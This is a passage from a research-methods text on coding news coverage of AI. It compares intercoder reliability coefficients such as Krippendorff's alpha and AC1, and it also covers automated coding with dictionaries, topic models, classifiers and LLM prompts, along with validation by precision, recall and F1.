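Feinstein and Cicchetti described the same effect for kappa in 1990. The broadest critique is *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2012), which examines 22 coefficients and uses 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities to illustrate 24 assumptions behind them. Its main objection to alpha, pi and kappa is that they assume coders guess deliberately and as much as possible.

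Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) illustrate the assumption with marbles in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. Each coder draws a marble from a collection whose colors are in the same proportions as the categories. If the two marbles match, both coders assign codes at random, and if they differ, both read the text and code it honestly. With the rare category, 4 percent of the marbles are the color for "yes" and 96 percent are the color for "no", so the marbles match 92 percent of the time. That leaves about 8 articles for honest coding. The coders agreed on 96 articles, about 4 more than the 92 expected from matching marbles, and 4 out of 8 gives the alpha of roughly one half.

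Real coders, by contrast, try to code every article correctly and guess only when they can't decide, which happens more often with difficult articles than with easy ones. If so, alpha removes a lot of agreement that came from careful reading.

Quarfoot and Levine, who are not part of Zhao's group, give an example in which alpha looks absurd. In *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (2016), three imaginary raters estimate the experience of seven pilots. They give 20 ratings of "1" and a single "2". Alpha is 0, although they agree completely about six of the seven pilots. A second team disagrees about all seven pilots but uses more of the scale, and its alpha is higher. The same problem appeared in real data, when eight experts rated 12 geometry problems on 14 scales. For the authenticity of the problems, the coefficients ranged from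 0.11 to 0.74, with alpha, Fleiss's kappa and a related kappa at the low end. The coefficients were close together on scales where the ratings were well spread.

### Krippendorff's reply

Krippendorff's strongest answer starts from the purpose of coding, which is to record differences between texts. Alpha is 0, Krippendorff writes, when observers cannot distinguish among units or assign values drawn at random from the overall distribution. On this reading, the chance term is a baseline for how often codes unrelated to the articles would differ, not a description of how coders behave. For the rare category, the coders disagreed half as often as shuffled codes would have, so their codes carry some information about which articles mention the category, but much less than one would expect from 96 percent agreement. When one coder marked an article "yes", the other did so only half the time.

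The same reasoning explains the pilots. If almost everyone gets a "1", the ratings provide hardly any evidence that the raters could recognize a "2". The raters may be excellent judges who met a uniform group, or they may give everyone a "1". *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes a similar disagreement over kappa. It reports that Gwet finds it unacceptable to treat all the ratings as random when estimating chance, while Kraemer and colleagues wrote in 2002 that it is difficult for any measure to reach high reliability in a very homogeneous population.

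AC1 can be misleadingly high when a category has too few cases to show whether coders can identify it. Suppose that two coders each mark two of 100 articles "yes", but never the same ones. They disagree about four articles and agree on no "yes" cases, yet AC1 is 0.96. Alpha is −0.02. Wongpakaran and colleagues found a similar gap when two raters interviewed ten patients to diagnose personality disorders. The raters agreed that nine patients did not have dependent personality disorder, and only one rater diagnosed it in the tenth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. The researchers count this in AC1's favor because it stays close to percent agreement, but kappa would be more useful to a clinic trying to find patients with the disorder.

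Krippendorff also argued in *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) that data with little variation provide little information about reliability. He proposed reporting two measures of that information, comparable to the power of a statistical test, alongside alpha. Confidence intervals for the example illustrate the problem. The jackknife method estimates uncertainty from how much a coefficient varies when it is recalculated with each article left out in turn. It gives a 95 percent interval for alpha of about 0.84 to 1.00 in the common case, but from slightly below 0 to 1 in the rare case, so two agreed cases provide little evidence of whether the codebook works.

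If the coders find no cases, alpha's formula divides zero by zero. Deen Freelon, who wrote the ReCal program, first thought alpha would then be 1, but corrected this to undefined in an update to *ReCal error log entry #1* (2008). Krippendorff's convention sets alpha to 0, while AC1 would be 1, and the data support none of these answers.

### What the two sides mean by reliability

Krippendorff replied to Zhao, Liu and Deng in 2013. According to *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* (2018), he dismissed most of their discoveries as "artifacts of being led astray by strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". After Feng criticized alpha in 2015, Krippendorff responded with another article, which defined reliability as the ability to rely on data when analyzing what the researcher wants to study.

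Feng and Zhao called this an arbitrary redefinition. They pointed out that Krippendorff himself had described alpha as a coefficient for measuring agreement among observers, coders, judges and raters. The 2018 article argued that the new definition disqualified alpha as a measure of agreement. The critics have a point about the wording, because a researcher who reads that alpha measures agreement will be surprised to see it fall when agreement has not changed. But their objection doesn't show that alpha is a poor measure of whether the data are usable.

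Feng and Zhao's more substantial objection is that the paradox persists even when a sample contains enough information by Krippendorff's own criteria, and they are right. A larger sample will narrow the interval around alpha, but alpha will stay low if coders keep making the same mistakes about a rare category. Krippendorff's argument about lack of information therefore explains why a small sample is inconclusive, but only his argument about telling articles apart can justify a low alpha in a large one.

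Critics also complain that alpha gives small samples higher scores, because it exceeds pi by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. This amount is (1 − pi) ÷ 2n, where n is the number of units, so with 100 articles and a pi of 0 it is only 0.005.

### The bar-length experiment

Zhao and colleagues (2022) tried to settle the dispute with a task whose correct answers they knew. More than 300 people in 53 cities judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers controlled the difficulty by showing two, four, six or eight bars at a time and making the two longest differ by one to eight pixels. They also varied how evenly the correct answers were distributed, from 50-50 to 99-1.

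The raters produced 9,950 pairs of judgments. The researchers sampled repeatedly from these pairs to build 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each, with four sessions for each combination of number of bars, difficulty and distribution. Each session stands for one reliability test.

To measure true reliability, Zhao and colleagues assumed that raters who guessed would choose between the two longest bars. Two such raters would both be wrong as often as they were both right, so the researchers estimated chance agreement as twice the share of sets that both raters got wrong, and subtracted it from percent agreement. For example, if a pair agreed on 70 of 100 sets and were both wrong on five of those, true reliability would be 0.60.

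They then used directional r squared to measure how well each coefficient predicted this figure. This is the square of the correlation with its original sign kept, and a value of 1 means perfect prediction.

| Coefficient | Directional r squared | Average value (true reliability was 0.56) | Average with answers split 50-50 | Average with answers split 99-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
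| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Alpha | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Alpha underestimated true reliability by about 31 points on average. When one answer was correct 99 percent of the time, it fell almost to zero, although true reliability stayed at about 0.55. Pi and kappa behaved almost identically. Alpha's estimate of chance agreement averaged 0.57, compared with the researchers' estimate of 0.13. Guessing increased strongly with difficulty, reaching 0.38 in the hardest sessions, but none of the coefficients properly accounted for this.

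The results also raised problems for AC1. Feng and Zhao had written in 2016 that its chance term had a strong positive correlation with difficulty, but in the experiment, on which both worked, the directional r squared between the chance term and difficulty was 0.009. AC1 came closest to true reliability on average, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to errors that offset each other.

The experiment is good evidence that alpha does not measure the share of agreements that coders reach without guessing. It is a less fair test of Krippendorff's claim because of how it defines true reliability. It defines it as percent agreement minus a correction that averaged 13 points, which favored percent agreement. The definition also ignores how the answers are distributed, so a coefficient that takes the distribution into account was bound to do badly when the researchers varied it.

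If the left bar were longer in only one of 100 sets, two raters who each chose the wrong bar 10 percent of the time would agree about 82 percent of the time and both be wrong 1 percent of the time. Their true reliability by the study's definition would therefore be 0.80, but alpha would be about 0.07. Each rater would answer "left" about 11 times, and roughly ten of those answers would be wrong. The 0.80 is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how often the raters judged correctly, but the 0.07 is a much better warning for one who wants to find the sets in which the left bar is longer.

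### How far bars resemble frames

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that visual judgments don't represent all tasks. They argue that alpha's supporters have advertised it as a general standard, so one failure is enough to refute that claim. This argument is fair against that claim, but it doesn't show that percent agreement would do better with news articles.

The experiment's method requires counting the agreements that are wrong. This is possible with bars, whose lengths can be measured, but Baden and colleagues argue that some texts support more than one code, and in those cases nobody can count the wrong agreements. Coders also make different kinds of mistakes from people comparing bars. People who cannot tell which of two bars is longer presumably guess, and their errors are about as likely to go one way as the other. Coders trained on the same list of frames may misread an article in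 the same way. They would then agree without guessing, so even a perfect correction for chance would not remove the error.

The raters in the experiment also did not know how often each answer would be correct. Coders of AI news know that most articles don't discuss human extinction, and many could rule it out after a few paragraphs. They will probably make far fewer false "yes" codes than people comparing nearly equal bars. Alpha for a rare category in a news study may therefore be higher than the bar experiment suggests.

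The experiment is most relevant to simple features that people can check, such as whether an article names a company. For frames and tone, it shows that alpha may be low in a skewed sample even when much of the coding is careful. It cannot show whether the codes capture the frame.

### Reporting agreement on a rare category

The four cell counts are the most useful thing to publish: how many articles both coders marked "yes", how many both marked "no", and how many each coder alone marked "yes". Readers can calculate any coefficient from these counts, and can also see how often the coders agreed when at least one of them thought the category applied. In the first example, they agreed on two of six such articles.

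Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, recommend choosing two or more coefficients that suit the situation, since no single coefficient suits every situation. They also report that some researchers, citing the 2022 experiment, have begun to publish percent agreement alone. That is a mistake for rare categories, because the experiment's suggested adjustment, subtracting about 15 points from percent agreement, would lower the 0.96 in the rare example to 0.81, although the coders agreed on only two "yes" articles.

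Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) provide a better model in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a study of Reddit posts about AI harms. Two researchers checked, among other things, whether a language model had summarized posts correctly. Nearly all the summaries passed, and the study reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1 together, with some kappas as low as 0. Researchers should choose their coefficients before the test, because otherwise it is tempting to emphasize whichever came out highest.

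Each coefficient also needs a confidence interval. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* found that the jackknife gives much better intervals for alpha than the usual bootstrap. In Krippendorff's example with four coders and twelve units, Gwet's interval for nominal alpha is 0.42 to 1 when it accounts only for the sampling of units, and 0.31 to 1 when it also accounts for the sampling of coders. A narrow interval does not guarantee that coders can identify a rare category reliably. In the rare-category example, the jackknife interval for AC1 is about 0.91 to 1.00, mainly because the coders agreed on so many articles that did not mention the category.

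Researchers should also enrich the reliability sample with likely positives, as in the earlier example of 500 search hits among 10,000 articles. This fits Krippendorff's advice that the sample represent the diversity of the texts. But it changes the coefficients even if the coders do exactly the same work. Suppose that each coder recognizes 90 percent of the articles that discuss catastrophic risk and wrongly marks 1 percent of the others, and that their errors are independent. With a very large sample, the results would be:

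| Articles that discuss the risk | Articles each coder marks "yes" | "Yes" codes that are correct | Percent agreement | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 27.7% | 97% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 45.5% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Enriching the sample from 1 to 30 percent catastrophic-risk articles nearly doubles alpha and lowers AC1, so AC1 also depends on prevalence. A low alpha can be a legitimate warning. In the first row, each coder would report almost twice as many catastrophic-risk articles as there are, even though percent agreement and AC1 are both 0.98.

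The alpha of 0.83 from the enriched sample shows that the coders can recognize the category when it is reasonably common. It does not describe the full collection, where only 1 percent of the articles discuss catastrophic risk. To estimate alpha there, the researcher has to weight the sampled articles back to their true proportions. A report should give both figures and label them. Calculating alpha separately for the search hits and the other articles doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all the decisions in the second group would be the same. *RedactionBench* (2026), which measured agreement about which parts of a text to redact, found that alpha collapsed within such groups even when raw agreement was high. For the articles without search hits, the researcher should report the number of disagreements instead.

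If the weighted alpha is too low, the researcher can have a second coder independently read every article that the first marked "yes". With the error rates in the table, the first coder would mark 189 of 10,000 articles, 90 of them correctly. The second coder would confirm 82 of the 189, 81 of them correctly. Reading those 189 articles again would raise the share of marked articles that are correct from 48% to 99%, but the count would miss 19 of the 100 true cases instead of 10. Coders who share a misunderstanding will confirm each other's mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

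## How dictionaries, topic models, classifiers and language models code text

A small team can read several hundred articles. For larger collections, researchers code the text automatically, usually with a dictionary, a topic model, a trained classifier or a large language model.

Three short texts show how these methods differ when the variable is tone towards AI in education and the codebook tells coders to record what the writer means. Kunjar and colleagues use the first two to explain the limits of counting words. One is "we are supportive of AI in education", and the other is the same sentence with "not" inserted before "supportive". The third is an invented headline, "Great news, parents: a chatbot will now grade the essays that chatbots write". Most people would code the first text as favorable and the other two as unfavorable.

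### Dictionaries

A dictionary in content analysis is a list of words for each category. To measure tone, a program counts the words in a text that appear on a positive list, subtracts the number that appear on a negative list and divides by the length of the text.

If "supportive" and "great" are the only listed words in the examples, the supportive sentence has one positive word in seven and scores 0.14. The negated sentence has one in eight and scores 0.13, which is lower only because the sentence is one word longer. The headline scores 0.08. The program codes all three as favorable.

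Researchers can add a rule that reverses a word's score if "not" comes shortly before it. This corrects the negated sentence but miscodes "we are not only supportive of AI in education but impatient for it". It doesn't affect the headline, which contains no negation.

General word lists also fail when the subject changes what a word implies. An article about software that finds tumors early may use "cancer" and "death" many times, so a general list will probably score it as negative. If the list includes "intelligence" as a positive word, every mention of artificial intelligence counts as positive.

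Dictionaries still work well for things that reporters name in only a few ways, such as a particular company. They give the same result every time, and anyone who has the word list can see why an article received its code.

### Topic models

A topic model groups texts by shared vocabulary, without categories set in advance, and the researcher decides what the groups are about. In the classic version, the researcher chooses the number of topics, say 20, and removes very common words. The program randomly assigns each remaining word in each article to a topic. It then goes through the words many times, reassigning each one, usually to a topic that is already common in that article and already includes that word elsewhere. "Teachers" and "homework" tend to end up in the same topic because they often occur in the same articles. The program produces a list of typical words for each topic and an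 estimate of how much of each article belongs to it.

A researcher who finds "students", "teachers", "essays" and "chatbot" at the top of one list might name the topic "AI in education". All three example texts would probably belong there. Researchers often remove "not" along with other common words. This leaves the supportive and negated sentences with the same three words, "supportive", "AI" and "education", so the model cannot tell them apart.

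For a similar reason, a topic is not a frame. The two articles about the hiring program that rejected women blamed different causes and recommended different remedies. Both would use words such as "hiring", "women", "company" and "data", so a topic model would probably assign them the same topic.

Kunjar and colleagues tried BERTopic, a newer method that groups texts by numerical representations of their meaning and then lists the words that distinguish each group. They applied it to 2,224 articles about mpox, and its topics overlapped with four of the seven frames that human coders had identified. But the topics were only lists of keywords, without a coherent account of causes, judgments or remedies. Researchers can use such lists to help choose which articles to read when developing a codebook.

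A topic model can give different results on different runs because the starting assignment is random and many groupings fit the articles about equally well. One run may put regulation and elections in a single topic that another run splits. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) note in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that researchers often fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. This lets others reproduce the run, but it doesn't show that the grouping is better than the alternatives. A researcher who reports growing coverage of regulation should check that the growth also appears with other seeds. Adding a new year of articles can also change the topics, and therefore the figures for earlier years.

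### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns categories from texts that people have already coded. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest, counts how often each word occurs in the texts of each category. To classify a new text, it starts with how common each category is and adjusts the odds for every word. Suppose favorable and unfavorable texts are equally common, "supportive" is four times as frequent in favorable texts, "not" is 0.8 times as frequent in them, and all other words are equally frequent in both. If a text uses "not" and "supportive" once each, as in "not supportive," Naive Bayes puts the odds that it is favorable at 3.2 to 1 (4 × 0.8).

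supportive sentence: odds of 4 to 1 that it is favorable, or 80 percent

negated sentence: odds of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to 1, or 76 percent

Naive Bayes codes both as favorable because it treats each word as independent evidence. The "not" slightly lowers the odds of a favorable code but doesn't reverse the meaning of "supportive". Researchers can also have the program count word pairs such as "not supportive", but this helps only if the pair occurs often enough in the coded texts. The headline would probably be coded as favorable too, since "great news" usually introduces something good.

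BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer, a neural network that represents each word in relation to the words around it. Its developers first trained it on a large amount of uncoded text, partly by hiding words and having it predict them. A researcher then continues the training with coded articles until the network's output matches the coders' categories as closely as possible. For a new text, BERT calculates a score for each category and assigns the highest-scoring one. It represents "supportive" differently when "not" precedes it, so it can learn to separate the two sentences. The headline is harder to classify, since Kunjar and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which automated methods of this generation did worse than people at detecting sarcasm, and BERT would need suitable examples to learn to detect it.

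BERT needs fewer coded examples than a model that starts with no knowledge of the language. Kunjar and colleagues coded 400 articles for frames, then trained Naive Bayes on all of them and BERT on 240, using the other 160 to evaluate BERT during training. They cite research suggesting that a few hundred examples can be enough for frames and that the performance of such classifiers levels off within a few thousand. A few hundred were also enough for Naive Bayes to identify articles about mpox, because those articles repeat the word.

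These numbers are misleading for rare categories. If one article in a hundred discusses catastrophic risk, a random sample of 400 would include only about four such articles, and coders would have to read about 20,000 to find 200. Researchers can use a keyword search to find likely examples, but the classifier may then learn to recognize only articles that use the search terms.

Classifiers also learn the coders' systematic mistakes, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. Long articles are another problem, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 400 words of English. A researcher who doesn't divide longer articles will lose everything after that point, including any warning near the end.

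### Giving a codebook to an LLM

In 2013, the political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart reviewed the automated methods then available, chiefly dictionaries, topic models and classifiers based on word counts. They argued that these methods used wrong but useful models of language and that researchers had to validate them for each new task. They wrote that the methods "will never replace careful and close reading of texts". Nakamura and colleagues explain that when a program and a person disagreed, researchers therefore usually treated the program as wrong.

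That assumption made sense for programs that could not follow a written definition. It is much weaker for recent LLMs, which agree with human coders about as often as the humans agree with each other. Grimmer and Stewart's advice to validate still applies, because an LLM's codes depend on the prompt, the model and the task.

An LLM generates text by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next token is. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes coding as a form of text completion: the model receives an instruction and an article, and continues with a category name. Most of the instruction, called the prompt, can come from the codebook. The table shows part of an invented prompt for the tone variable. The prompt's structure follows *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) and the standard prompt that Timoneda and Vallejo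 Vera propose.

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Code the text's tone towards AI in education. Assign exactly one label. |
| Label and definition | UNFAVORABLE: The writer presents AI in schools or universities as mainly harmful, foolish or unwelcome. |
| Clarification | Code what the writer means. Ironic praise is unfavorable. |
| Exclusion | Criticism of schools that has nothing to do with AI does not count. |
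| Boundary rule | If the text gives benefits and harms similar weight, use NEUTRAL. |
| Positive example | "At last, a tutor that is always confident and usually wrong." |
| Negative example | "Schools are failing our children, and AI tutors could help." |
| Output format | Answer with the label only. |

A current LLM would probably code all three texts correctly with this prompt. The clarification makes the headline a fairer test because it specifies whether to code the literal or the intended meaning.

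Nakamura and colleagues switched six parts of a prompt on and off to create 64 prompts, then tested them on seven open-weight LLMs, which researchers can download and run themselves. Rules stating what counts as "yes" and "no" increased agreement with human coders by about 3 percentage points. Related label wording added 1.6 points, and giving the model a role, such as expert, added 1.3. A description of the original study and its data had almost no effect.

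In zero-shot coding, the prompt contains only instructions, while few-shot coding adds coded examples. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest five to ten examples per category. The researcher should not use the same examples to test the model, because the prompt already contains their codes.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also recommend a rolling window, which adds the model's earlier codes to the prompt to keep later ones consistent. An early mistake could then influence later codes, much like drift in human coders, so coding the texts in random order is safer here too.

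The output format matters because another program has to convert each answer into data. A script that searches for "favorable" will also find it inside "unfavorable". *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) lists this conversion among the choices that can bias results, along with the model, its settings and the prompt. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask for the label and a confidence rating in JSON, a structured format that programs can read.

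Older, smaller models sometimes ignored the format. Halterman and Keith examined 62 answers that Mistral-7B gave when coding party manifestos with a 142-category codebook. In 45 percent, the model broke the instructions, for example by giving several labels or inventing one. Among the answers they examined for two shorter codebooks, this happened in 0 percent with 12 categories and 2 percent with 8.

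If prompting is not enough, researchers can fine-tune an LLM by training it further on coded texts. Kunjar and colleagues gained little from fine-tuning a small model on 400 articles. Halterman and Keith gained much more from almost 21,000 short reports of political violence, although the improvement leveled off after about a tenth of the training. An LLM may therefore need thousands of examples before fine-tuning is worthwhile, and a team that has coded that many could train BERT instead.

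### Repeated runs and several models

LLMs usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt and article can produce different codes. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model normally chooses the most likely token. Nakamura and colleagues ran each of seven models ten times on 1,400 texts at a temperature of 1 and counted how often a model gave the same text different codes across runs.

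| Model | Texts on which the human coders agreed | Texts on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13% | 31% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 1% | 2% |

A researcher could use repeated runs of GPT-OSS-20B to find difficult texts for people to review, but repeated runs of Gemma would miss nearly all of the texts that the human coders disagreed on.

A model can be stable and still perform poorly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Gemma 4 three times on a political advertising task and obtained low F1 scores of 0.513, 0.512 and 0.514. Repeated runs test only what Krippendorff calls stability.

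Researchers can also have several models code each text and take the majority code. If three models each miscode 10 percent of articles and their errors are independent, the majority code is wrong for 2.8 percent of articles, but if they all miscode the same articles, it is wrong for 10 percent.

LLMs share many errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had five of them code about 2,900 tweets by American politicians for incivility. For an average pair of models, 52 percent of the tweets that at least one model miscoded were miscoded by both. If the models' errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 13 percent. All five miscoded 298 tweets. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained on coded tweets, coded 182 of these correctly, but the five LLMs would have outvoted it in a majority vote.

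Timoneda and Vallejo Vera conclude that a combination of models should include different kinds. Their evidence supports this, but they count a classification as correct when it matches the human code. RoBERTa was trained on many of those codes and may have learned the coders' debatable habits as well as the concept of incivility. People should therefore review the tweets on which the models disagree, since either a model or the original code may be wrong.

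### Problems with LLM coding

Small changes in a prompt can change the codes a language model assigns. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts, all intended to mean the same thing, for sorting questions by the kind of answer they required. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 percent across the prompts, even at a temperature of zero. Taking the majority code from ten prompts reduced the variation by about 90 percent. The prompts that Liu quotes listed categories such as "Entity" and "Description" without defining them, so a fuller codebook might have produced steadier results.

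The type of change matters too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that replacing words with synonyms changed the result by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while rearranging clauses produced differences of 8 to 28 points. In Nakamura and colleagues' test of 64 prompts, the codes generally varied more on texts that had divided the human coders. The 2026 evidence still supports concern about wording, especially for borderline texts, but it comes largely from small or older models and cannot show how sensitive the strongest current models are.

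The order of the categories can also affect how an LLM codes text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, cite evidence that LLMs tend to favor options listed earlier and have more difficulty as the number of categories grows. Researchers can check for an order effect by reversing the list and coding the same articles again.

A model may also rely on a category's name and ignore its definition. The catastrophic-risk entry in the sample codebook excludes job losses, but a model that relied on the name might still apply it to "AI will wipe out half of office jobs". Halterman and Keith tested this by giving each definition the name of a different category. The two small models they tested did worse, which suggests the models had relied partly on the names.

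Newer models seem better at using detailed rules. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the codebook for one task, agreement with human coders rose for most recent models but fell for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. This evidence is indirect because clearer rules could also help a model that relies partly on names. Researchers can repeat the name-swapping test with their own codebook.

Unannounced model changes remain a serious problem for researchers who use models hosted by a company. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, cites earlier research that found that the behavior of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed within three months. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI model names containing "latest" can refer to a new version without notice. If a newer version applied the code "risk" more strictly, a team that coded 2024 articles with the old version and 2026 articles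 with the new one would find a false decline in risk coverage. Coding all the articles with one fixed version avoids this.

The company may retire even a fixed version, making it unavailable. Trišović analyzed the use of 62 LLMs in scientific papers and found that use peaked about four years after release for models from 2019, but after a year and a half for models from 2023. These figures measure popularity, not availability, but they suggest that researchers now move to new models much sooner. An open-weight model avoids both problems if the researcher saves its files.

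A language model can score well on published test data because those data were part of its training material. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls this "contamination". The model may reproduce answers it has memorized, so its score will not show how well it codes new articles. Some creators of test data add a unique string of characters so that developers can filter the data out of training material.

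This is still a reason to distrust high scores on well-known tests, but it cannot easily explain Nakamura and colleagues' results, because the human codes in that study were new and the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The articles may have been in the training data, however. A recent model might judge a prediction from 2023 by what happened afterwards, so the prompt should tell it to consider only what the article says.

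Long articles remain difficult to code, although many LLMs can now accept them in full. Nakamura and colleagues found that as texts became longer, LLMs agreed less with people, and the human coders also disagreed more with each other.

Coding an article paragraph by paragraph makes each decision simpler but can create false positives. Suppose a model wrongly labels 1 percent of paragraphs as containing catastrophic risk, and these errors are independent. If one positive paragraph is enough to mark the whole article, the model will wrongly mark about 11 percent of twelve-paragraph articles. If the category applies to only one article in a hundred, most of the marked articles will be false positives. As with human coders, a second check of the positives would remove some of these errors.

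### Choosing a method

For a small project, hand coding may be cheaper than any of these methods, because preparing and testing a prompt also takes time, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* points out. Every method also requires human coding to check the results, which the costs below exclude.

| Method | Main cost | What the researcher needs | What others can audit |
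|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Time to write and revise the list; almost no computing | A word list and counting rules | The exact reason for every code |
| Topic model | Time to interpret and name the topics; modest computing | Enough articles to show patterns, and usually a number of topics | Settings, seed, word lists and the articles behind each name |
| Naive Bayes | Hand coding; almost no computing | Typically several hundred coded texts, more for rare categories | The coded texts and the weight of each word |
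| BERT and its variants | Hand coding and moderate computing | A few hundred to a few thousand coded texts | The coded texts and saved model, but not a simple reason for each code |
| Open-weight LLM | A suitable computer, or often $0.50 to $1.50 an hour to rent one, according to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | A codebook written as a prompt, with optional examples | The prompt, settings and saved model, but usually not the full training data |
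| LLM on a company's servers | A fee for the text processed | A codebook written as a prompt, with optional examples, and permission to send the articles to the company | The prompt, settings, version name and saved answers, but not the model itself; others can rerun the coding only while that version is available |

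## Checking machine coding against human coding

A program will assign a code to any article, even if the code is wrong. Researchers therefore validate a machine coder by comparing a sample of its codes with reference labels, the codes that people gave to the same articles. Published studies often do this inadequately. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that had used an LLM to measure a social concept. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks and reported no validation for eight of them. One team used an LLM to code headlines for four concepts but validated the codes only for the concept most central to its research question.

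### Building the test set

Validation starts once human coders can apply the codebook reliably. The researcher removes duplicates and irrelevant articles from those the machine will code, then draws a random test set from the rest. A good score on a public collection of coded texts cannot replace this test, because those texts may be shorter or clearer than news articles and their labels may have been in the model's training data. The test set must be large enough to contain the categories of interest. Desai and colleagues describe a case in which the human codes covered only 50 of 68,000 posts.

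The researcher also needs a separate development set for writing the prompt, choosing a model or training a classifier.

At least two people then code the test set independently, without seeing the machine's codes. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, cites an experiment in which LLM suggestions changed the labels people chose in subjective tasks. Reference labels assigned with such help can make a model look more accurate than it is. The researcher calculates alpha from the independent codes and, if it is too low, revises the codebook before testing a machine against it. The coders then settle their disagreements, still without seeing the machine's codes, because otherwise they might resolve close cases in its favor.

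Finally, the researcher fixes the prompt, the model version, the settings and the script that turns answers into codes, and runs the machine on the test set once. Suppose the researcher instead tries 20 prompts on the test set, each of which would find 80 percent of the risk articles in the long run. If the set contains 50 such articles and the prompts err independently, the best prompt will find about 45 on average, for an apparent recall of 0.90. Real prompts share many errors, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. If the test result is disappointing, the researcher can return to the development set, but the next test needs new articles.

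### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose 50 of 500 test articles contain a rare risk frame, according to the reference labels. The machine flags 60 articles, 40 of them correctly.

| | Reference: present | Reference: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: present | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Machine: absent | 10 | 430 | 440 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Precision and recall are defined as they are for a search string. F1 is their harmonic mean, and accuracy is percent agreement with the reference.

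precision = 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67

recall = 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80

F1 = 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

accuracy = (40 + 430) ÷ 500 = 0.94

kappa = (0.94 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) = 0.69

The accuracy of 94 percent is only 4 points higher than the 90 percent a machine would score by coding every article "absent". Such coding would find no risk articles, and its recall and kappa would both be 0. F1 leaves out the 430 articles that both the machine and the coders marked "absent", so they can't raise it. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it also stays close to the lower of the two. A machine that flagged all 500 articles would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, which gives an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18.

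Readers should check how a paper defines these measures. Kunjar and colleagues describe recall as the share of the machine's negative codes that the reference also labels negative, which is negative predictive value. In the example, negative predictive value would be 430 ÷ 440, or 0.98, although the machine missed a fifth of the risk articles. For the machine that never finds the frame, it would be 0.90. Kunjar and colleagues define precision and F1 correctly, so the mistake may be only in the description.

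Averages over categories can hide poor results on a rare one, as in the earlier example of a filter for AI articles. Here the F1 is 0.97 for "absent" and 0.73 for "present", so the weighted F1 is 0.94 and the macro-F1, the plain average of the two scores, is 0.85. Only the 0.73 describes how well the machine codes the risk frame.

Each figure also needs a confidence interval. Recall is calculated from only the 50 articles that contain the frame, not all 500, so its 95 percent interval is about 0.67 to 0.89. Precision is calculated from the 60 flagged articles, and its interval is about 0.54 to 0.77. Estimating a recall of 0.80 to within 0.05 would take about 250 articles that contain the frame, which would require a random sample of about 2,500.

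### Results for each period, outlet and language

A machine can do well overall and badly on part of the corpus. Suppose that 20 of the 50 risk articles date from before ChatGPT and 30 from after it. The machine finds 12 of the early ones and 28 of the later ones, so recall is 0.60 in the first period and 0.93 in the second. Overall recall is 0.80, but the machine coding would show growing attention to risk even if the coverage had not changed. Such a gap in recall could easily arise if the researcher wrote the prompt while reading recent articles.

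Outlets can differ in the same way, because a tabloid and a business newspaper describe risk in different words. Languages probably differ more, but there is less evidence about them. *Large Language Model Hacking* reviewed 93 papers on coding with LLMs and found that about three quarters used only English text. A study that compares German and American coverage of AI therefore needs reference labels in both languages, from coders who read them well.

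Reporting results separately for each period or outlet requires more articles. With 20 risk articles from the early period, the confidence interval for recall is about 0.39 to 0.78. Sampling equal numbers from each group helps with the smaller ones, but the researcher then has to weight the groups by their true size to calculate an overall figure.

### Testing rare categories

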